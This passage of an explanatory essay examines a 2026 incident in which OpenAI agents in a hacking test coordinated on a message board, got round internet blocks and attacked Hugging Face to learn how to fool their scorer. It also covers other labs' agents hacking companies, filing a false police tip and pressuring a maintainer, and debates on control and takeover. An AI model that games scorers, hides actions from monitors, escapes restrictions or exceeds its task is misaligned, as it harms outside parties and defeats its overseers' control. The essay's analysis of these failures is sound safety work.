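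OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Late that month, an internal team saw one agent doing this and noticed that some were getting onto the internet. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared service and it failed. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

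### What were the agents looking for?

According to early press accounts, the agents were trying to get the test answers. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data.

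According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They no longer needed an answer key, because within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

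The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they had concluded about the scorer.

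The evidence about motives has some weaknesses. It comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could cover, and they spent six days at the company and could not run the main model themselves. They had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the records, agents had also disguised some of their actions, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer on a small scale. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable, because the investigators could check them against the message board.

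In October, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed to how OpenAI marked the test. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an agent that admitted it could not solve a task received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. An agent that was going to fail anyway could therefore try to cheat without risking a lower mark. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what happened. It would also explain why the warning in the instructions had so little effect, since many agents were going to get the threatened mark anyway.

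### Other incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, companies searched their records for similar cases and found some earlier ones. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

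Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins that began with tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Testers had asked the models, in an invented scenario, to break into another machine on the network and find a secret. A week later Meta said that a mistake in setting up a test had let one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used passwords it found in a public collection of code in the others. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

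These cases are partly related, because the same security firm, Irregular, ran the tests for Meta and Google, and it said Meta's case came from a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. The agents had less reason to hold back than those at OpenAI, because people had told them to break into a machine, and an agent in a badly set-up test could easily treat a real company as part of the exercise.

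Outsiders found some incidents before the companies reported them. In September, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, reported that OpenAI's agents appeared to have tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found crude attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. These resembled the other activity, but Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

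In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website had a form for people with information about the murder, so the model filled it in. The site treated the message as spam, and the tip never reached the police. The model didn't hack anything, and it was much less capable than those at OpenAI.

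Anthropic also published a review of Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's tests, in which the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

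People may now also see rogue agents where there are none. In November, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence that AI was involved.

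### Did the agents go rogue?

Many headlines said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in a widely read essay that told the story as a drama about three successive "civilizations" of bots. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects that such language makes software sound human and distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI.

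Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point to NPR two days after OpenAI's announcement: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks the talk of rogue models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products sound extremely powerful. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, also blames sloppiness, and says that systems built for this test are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers.

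OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. The company already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It believes the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this is a judgment made in hindsight. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

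But Cools also said that the AI had followed specific instructions, and the later reports contradict him. OpenAI had asked for "complex attack paths", but it had also told the agents which flaw to use and had not asked them to attack another company. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because Hugging Face was not its assigned target. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed as if someone with authority had approved the attack.

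More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, so it is hard to dismiss the attack as one faulty run among tens of thousands. Among the small minority that did not join, some read the board, described the attack as clearly unethical and left, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

Shea-Blymyer was most struck by the choice of Hugging Face, which no human had suggested, as far as anyone could tell. He called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking with a language model. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts that the agents kept the goal OpenAI gave them, since they were still trying to get a good score. But he finds it deeply misleading to say that they did not go rogue, because harm from the single-minded pursuit of an assigned goal is what people have long warned about. Wiener, for example, described a war machine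 that wins on points while the country is destroyed.

Part of the disagreement is about what "going rogue" means. The agents did go rogue if it means doing serious harm that nobody asked for, by methods the instructions ruled out, but nobody has shown that they did if it means acquiring a new purpose.

The critics are mainly asking who is responsible, while Shea-Blymyer is describing what the agents did without direction. Both can be right. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger escapes, the zookeeper is to blame, even though nobody directed where the tiger went. The harder it is to predict what agents will do, the more careless it is to run them without the usual safeguards.

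This also removes much of the conflict over human-like language. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that treating agents as human-like is a better way to predict their behaviour. Someone could follow his advice and expect agents under pressure to behave like a class of students who have found a way to cheat, while still holding OpenAI responsible for every server the agents broke into. Olson warns that readers may start by using the comparison to predict behaviour and end up blaming the agents.

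The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) proposes a description between the two. A "normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises from how the parts of a complicated system interact, even if no single part fails badly. The repair in early July fits this description, because one team had seen the agents' messages and another erased them without understanding what they were. But the term can make an accident sound unavoidable, and Khlaaf would deny that this one was.

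### Which kinds of control failed?

People made every one of these systems, so authorship was never in doubt, and it did not prevent any of the break-ins.

The instructions failed in different ways. OpenAI gave its agents a clear rule about how to do their task, and they broke it. In the misconfigured tests, the testers stated the goal but were wrong about where the agents could pursue it. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 were so broad that a false police report could count as an example task. Public information about the Medicare case doesn't show what OpenAI had asked the agent to do.

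OpenAI's failure to predict what its agents would do is the most serious, because the company was running the test to learn what its models could do. It expected them to try to hack software, but not that agents with separate tasks would organise themselves, although some had begun to do so in May. Since the attack, OpenAI has built a test that measures how often a model attacks its systems during ExploitGym, so it may predict this particular behaviour better in future. The testers working for Meta made a more ordinary mistake. They did not know their model could reach the internet, so they had no reason to ask what it would do there.

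People had much more trouble noticing what the agents were doing than stopping them. Hugging Face detected the break-in within days, but OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents were doing, and by then the attack had ended. Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records. The Australian public learned of the agent's visit to the Medicare site more than three months after it happened. Once OpenAI's staff knew what was happening, they could end the tests, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe agents preventing them. Mythos 5 is a partial exception, since telling it to change course did not work well, but AISI could still stop the runs.

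People at OpenAI did lose control, in the sense that for more than a week hundreds of agents did things that nobody there had asked for or knew about. They could still switch the agents off, which makes this less alarming than the word "rogue" suggests. But an off switch is of limited use to people who do not know they need it, as Wiener pointed out in the case of the bottle factory.

Collective control was also weak. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the organisations that the other models hacked. Albanese could complain about the delay, but he depended on the company to tell him what its agent had done.

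### How the agents differed from a worm

The Morris worm used the same few methods everywhere, which helped programmers keep it out. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, changed their methods when they were blocked. After security staff closed their route to the internet in early July, agents found another on 8 July. When Hugging Face rejected some of their sign-ups because they looked like bots, the agents tried to find ways around that too.

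The worm also copied itself to whatever vulnerable machines it could reach, whereas the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold information about the scorer. Choosing targets this way makes an attack harder for defenders to anticipate, because they would have to know what the agents are working on. Hugging Face had no way to know that it had become relevant to another company's test.

The agents divided up the work, whereas copies of Morris's worm interfered with one another, which is how his mistake came to light. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others found agents that had nearly used up their allotted computing and pressed them into running experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But agents also duplicated one another's work, overloaded shared machines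 and ignored requests to pause.

In one important respect, the agents were easier to control than the worm. Morris could not call his worm back because the copies were running on other people's computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems, but the model weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore shut down the model that chose the agents' commands, even when those commands ran elsewhere.

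That advantage would disappear if agents copied a model's weights to computers outside the company, or if someone ran an equally capable model whose weights were already public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that keeps running after people try to remove it. The July attack is weak evidence for this forecast, because the agents lost most of their access to Hugging Face as soon as the company cancelled their login details.

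## Can limits outside the model keep AI under control?

Hugging Face cancelled the agents' login details without having to change the model or know why the agents were there. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should control AI mainly this way, by limiting what a system can access and do, because training it to behave well has proved unreliable. They made this argument, the safety half of their normal-technology thesis, in April 2025 and restated it that September.

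### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains and bodies as people in the Stone Age, but modern knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. An AI system's power also depends on more than its intelligence. A model that understands banking perfectly cannot move money unless someone gives it access to an account or it finds a way to take that access.

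People who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) usually doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from becoming powerful. They therefore work on alignment, to keep a powerful system from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop AI's capability from turning into power, though they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Employers, regulators and courts therefore get many chances to set conditions before a new capability affects society. The guide says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system. It describes the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. If people fail to set the limits, the prediction will be wrong but the advice may still be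 good.

The people who enforce the limits also have to keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, because the two see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much. When a real job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

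Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion looks less safe now. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such tests prove little, because people often give to charity willingly. That is a fair point, but it makes their prediction hard to test, because it would be unethical for researchers to talk people into doing something dangerous.

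### The kinds of limit

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control focus on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other is having a person approve every action, which loses most of the benefit of automation.

They list many limits between these extremes, most of them from other branches of engineering. Auditors can check a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring can alert people when it behaves unusually. Security engineers follow a rule of "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system that passes a set threshold, much as the five-second pause halted trading on the exchange in 2010. Designers can make actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI system can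 check a more capable one. Financial controls, safety regulations and licences also limit what an organisation can do with AI.

The head of the research group could use several of these limits on her secretary agent. She could keep her unpublished results out of its reach, hold each outgoing message for an hour so that she could cancel it, and stop the agent if it sent more than a certain number in a day. She would not need to know whether the agent was aligned. The limits would also help if an outsider tricked it with a message.

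A model often lacks the information it needs to refuse misuse. A criminal planning phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, may ask only for a persuasive email, as a marketing department might. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch misaligned AI by trying it on minor jobs first. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then withdraw it long before anyone let it run a factory. This works only if bad behaviour shows up early, which is less certain if models behave better when a situation looks like a test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can look for it by examining the inside of a model and by using other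 AI.

Companies also need a reason to go to this trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will often provide one, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it.

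Social media went differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds do, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Judging by these examples, outside limits work best where people can trace harm to a product and someone can withdraw permission to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument because much of it is secret and it faces different pressures.

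### When AI outmatches its overseers

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of safety while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the project expects AI to become far more capable than its overseers, and it thinks limits borrowed from ordinary computer security will fail once that happens.

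AI Futures illustrates the limits of security with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably keep out everyone else, but nothing will keep out Mossad. An intelligence agency facing such an enemy cannot rely on computer security alone. It also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the other side, which is the equivalent of alignment. AI Futures would prefer not to create an AI system that works against people in the first place.

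The comparison with intelligence agencies also gives a little support to the case for limits outside the model. Agencies screen their staff, but they also restrict what each employee can see, because screening sometimes fails. AI Futures would presumably accept this reasoning for people. Its concern is that an AI system could be so much more capable than its overseers that the restrictions would not hold.

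In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an AI system cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design. In their view, the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems would remain even if AI companies achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little human help. For example, a better model would still need a regulator's permission to fly an aircraft.

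AI Futures has already suggested that superintelligent AI could get round that by influencing the officials who grant permission. Neither side can prove its case about systems that do not exist. But OpenAI's agents got past the barrier between them and the internet without any change to their design, and entered Hugging Face using login details that a person had left exposed. Limits outside the model depend on the people who maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happens.

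They also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 some people thought a global COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about. It grants that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but argues that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were sure they were safe.

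In their joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They wrote that people should not rely on alignment as the last or only defence, or give any AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. They also wrote that current AI should not have independent control of critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* group thinks people might hand over some of these later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe.

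Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that if strong AGI came into use within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. So the two groups recommended much the same precautions for the AI of 2025, but disagreed about how long those would be enough.

### Resilience or restriction

The disagreement is harder to set aside when governments have to choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover from it. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, more technical experts in government and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. But they also want to encourage competition, partly by letting developers publish their models' weights. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to act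 cautiously and be ready to change course.

The alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor object that many products would then depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could affect them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s partly for this reason, and CrowdStrike's faulty update later caused widespread failures without an attacker.

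In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted only the economic half of the normal-technology thesis. He noted that US growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI were growing. But he thought the risks were abnormal, because AI acquires dangerous abilities that its developers do not expect, including in hacking and biology. He therefore defended "extraordinary" regulation that could stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson also credited Narayanan and Kapoor with observing that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos", so even a normal technology can be alarming to live with.

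In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. But they argued that resilience would cost less than restriction. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

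Restriction would also have to become stricter over time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would therefore have to restrict published weights and probably access to the companies' own models. It would face the same choice with the next powerful technology.

A resilient society would make harmful acts harder to carry out. A terrorist who got instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials without restricting any model. They can also pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, which lack the staff to do it themselves.

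The cost comparison is somewhat unfair. Thompson had not said exactly which restrictions he wanted, so Kapoor and Narayanan compared the estimated cost of a strict version with that of resilience done well. They admit the US government has not done it well. Resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and companies to cooperate, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a company. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They also grant that restrictions might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

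Resilience works better against misuse than against an agent that does something nobody asked for. People who defend a bank know roughly what criminals are after, and a laboratory that screens orders can refuse a suspicious one whoever placed it. Hugging Face did not know what OpenAI's agents were after. It locked them out within days, but they had already taken private data. OpenAI could have prevented the attack far more easily, because it ran the agents and could have read their messages.

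### What the authors changed after the attack

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without alignment did not seem "particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they called control "not a solved problem". They still think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they now say more capable agents will need better methods, and companies will also need usable tools and will have to organise their work so that staff use them.

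They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so that its ability in one area, such as hacking, can advance much faster than they expected. And they gave too little attention to risks during development and testing.

That last admission is the most damaging, because the 2025 argument depended on harm arising when people deploy AI, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model that most of the attacking agents used. Running hundreds of agents on connected computers could count as a kind of deployment, which would save the principle, but the many chances to set conditions would still be missing. No customer, regulator or court had any say before those agents started work, so the only limits were the ones OpenAI had set for itself.

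Narayanan and Kapoor say the incidents partly support their view. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and people did learn of these agents while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, saw the same events as a much more serious warning. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better, and that companies could hide the problem.

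Cotra bases her percentage on intuition rather than measurement. Her worry about hidden traces has more evidence behind it, since OpenAI itself found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. The Nation concludes that governments should regulate aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to clarify companies' liability and set standards for how companies organise their safety work, which is closer to regulation than the two writers' critics might expect.

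### Did the pauses of 2026 show working control?

The companies stopped some of their own work after the summer's incidents. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

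On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.

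OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as they predicted that organisations would not give wider access to a system that failed earlier tests. It also shows that a company can withhold a model even after presumably spending a great deal of money on it.

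But OpenAI ran those tests itself and decided what to do about the results. It will also decide when to resume training, since it promised only to wait until it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI warns in The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", but the company can act on that warning or change its mind.

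Anthropic had already dropped a promise of this kind. Until February 2026, its safety policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a reason, since a careful company that pauses alone may fall behind a careless one. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy allows Anthropic to continue when a pause might be most useful. Anthropic still paused some work in August, which either policy allowed.

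In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could notice problems much sooner than outsiders did in July, but their ability to stop anything would depend on the powers the company gave them.

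On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures closely resemble the limits Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026).

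The companies were acting partly under pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the public reaction to the incidents as fierce and credit people who worry about AI safety with keeping up the pressure. In AI as Normal Technology, they leave open whether this will lead companies to change meaningfully, and call it a test of their framework.

The 2026 pauses therefore show that companies can intervene in their own work, at least once they know something is wrong. They are much weaker evidence of collective control. Cruise could not restore its own licence after losing it, however much it wanted to catch up with Waymo. OpenAI, by contrast, can end its pause when it decides its safeguards are good enough, and the accord gives nobody the legal power to overrule it.

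## Can a society that depends on AI still change course, and who answers for harm?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without cutting off any customers, because it had not released the model. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and tax offices had built their work around for ten years, just as the internet is harder to shut down now that so many people depend on it.

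### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

Changing course gets harder for political as well as practical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a new technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it. For example, a company that has dismissed its translators cannot rehire them all in a week, and the firm that sells it translation software will probably lobby against rules that would encourage it to rehire them.

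Collingridge thought control was possible, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite his dilemma much more often than his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and prevent any one technology from becoming too entrenched. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could follow this advice by keeping enough radiologists in practice to manage without the AI for a month. This costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

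AI fits the dilemma only partly. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, so the period when few people use it may be very short. But most use at work was still light in May 2026, so changing course is probably easier now than it will be later.

### How people can lose direction while every machine obeys

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) questioned three common beliefs: that people understand best the things they make, that they firmly control those things, and that technology is neutral. Winner, a political theorist, was writing about technology in general, and his argument does not depend on machines malfunctioning.

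His clearest example is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s, a schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their region to use for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own, because snowmobiles were fast enough to do the annual roundup in a single operation. They gave up the old winter herding that had kept them close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because running from the machines put too much strain on pregnant females.

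Snowmobiles cost money to buy and maintain, so many families had to sell their reindeer, and some herders became wage labourers. A very equal society became unequal very quickly. The herders had adopted the snowmobile to make their work faster, and it did, but it also brought changes they had not chosen. Once these were under way, most families could only adapt.

Winner called this "technological drift". He thought it was a particular problem for democracies, which rely on people to organise and defend their interests. People often learn that a technology threatens their interests only after it has harmed them, when they can do little except ask for compensation. More research might give them earlier warning, but Winner doubted that this would be enough.

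He goes too far in calling modern technologies "tools without handles". Governments did eventually get rid of leaded petrol, so collective control can work, even if slowly. The snowmobile also needed a driver, and reindeer herding still needed herders, whereas AI might remove the need for people to do the work at all.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

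1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these institutions on their side in two ways. They vote, protest and choose what to buy, and they do work that the institutions cannot function without.
3. If AI does that work instead, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
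4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area will lead to losses in others, as when companies use their money to influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to affect what happens to them, or even to get what they need to live.

In the economy, the second step depends on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Companies make coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make things for people who had no other income.

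States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need historically gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces and revenue from taxing AI companies would have less to fear from its citizens and less to gain by pleasing them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* provides some evidence for the comparison, reporting that many oil-dependent countries, including Saudi Arabia, Angola and Kazakhstan, are significantly less democratic than similar countries without oil. Political scientists dispute how general the effect is, though, and Norway stayed democratic after it found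 oil. Norway already had strong democratic institutions, as many countries adopting AI do. But it still needed its citizens to work, so it does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed them to.

None of this requires AI to disobey. Suppose a company tells its AI to cut costs, a ministry tells its AI to draft clearer regulations, and a police force tells its AI to prevent riots. Each system could do exactly what its users want, and they could switch it off at any time, but the public could still end up with fewer jobs, laws that nobody can follow without AI, and no effective way to protest. People would have specification and intervention for every system but no longer have collective control.

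The obvious remedies could also cause problems. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. A country could limit its use of AI, but it might fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including limits on what AI can own and "AI delegates" that argue for people's interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

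### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only processes that reinforce one another and leaves out those that would slow them down. The account shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened in history. People also react to what they expect. If customers expect a bank to fail, they may all withdraw their money and make even a sound bank fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a major social conflict before AI could take over much of the work. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

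The events of 2026 give this objection some support, since public anger after the Hugging Face attack pressured companies to change. But Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become less effective as automated security forces get better at predicting and stopping protests, and the public might lose the conflict Jedlička describes.

According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes may matter less to a government that does not need the voters for anything else. Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, and many live on money from the state, yet politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. But they live in countries that still need most other people to work, so their influence may not last if nobody's work is needed.

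*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by a few people gaining extreme power. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system aligned with their interests might govern better and even increase their effective control. This is a reasonable challenge, but it depends on whose interests the system serves, because a system could faithfully serve a ministry without serving the public.

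The same reply includes the question of why people could not deal with the problems as they appear. A gradual process gives more warning than a sudden one, and honest AI advisers might help people notice it. But Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt that noticing would be enough, because by then people might depend heavily on the systems they wanted to change.

I think the argument shows that obedient AI would not guarantee collective control. Whether institutions would abandon people they no longer needed is untested, because no modern economy has been able to do without most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether this is starting to happen by measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

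### Can a human overseer keep control?

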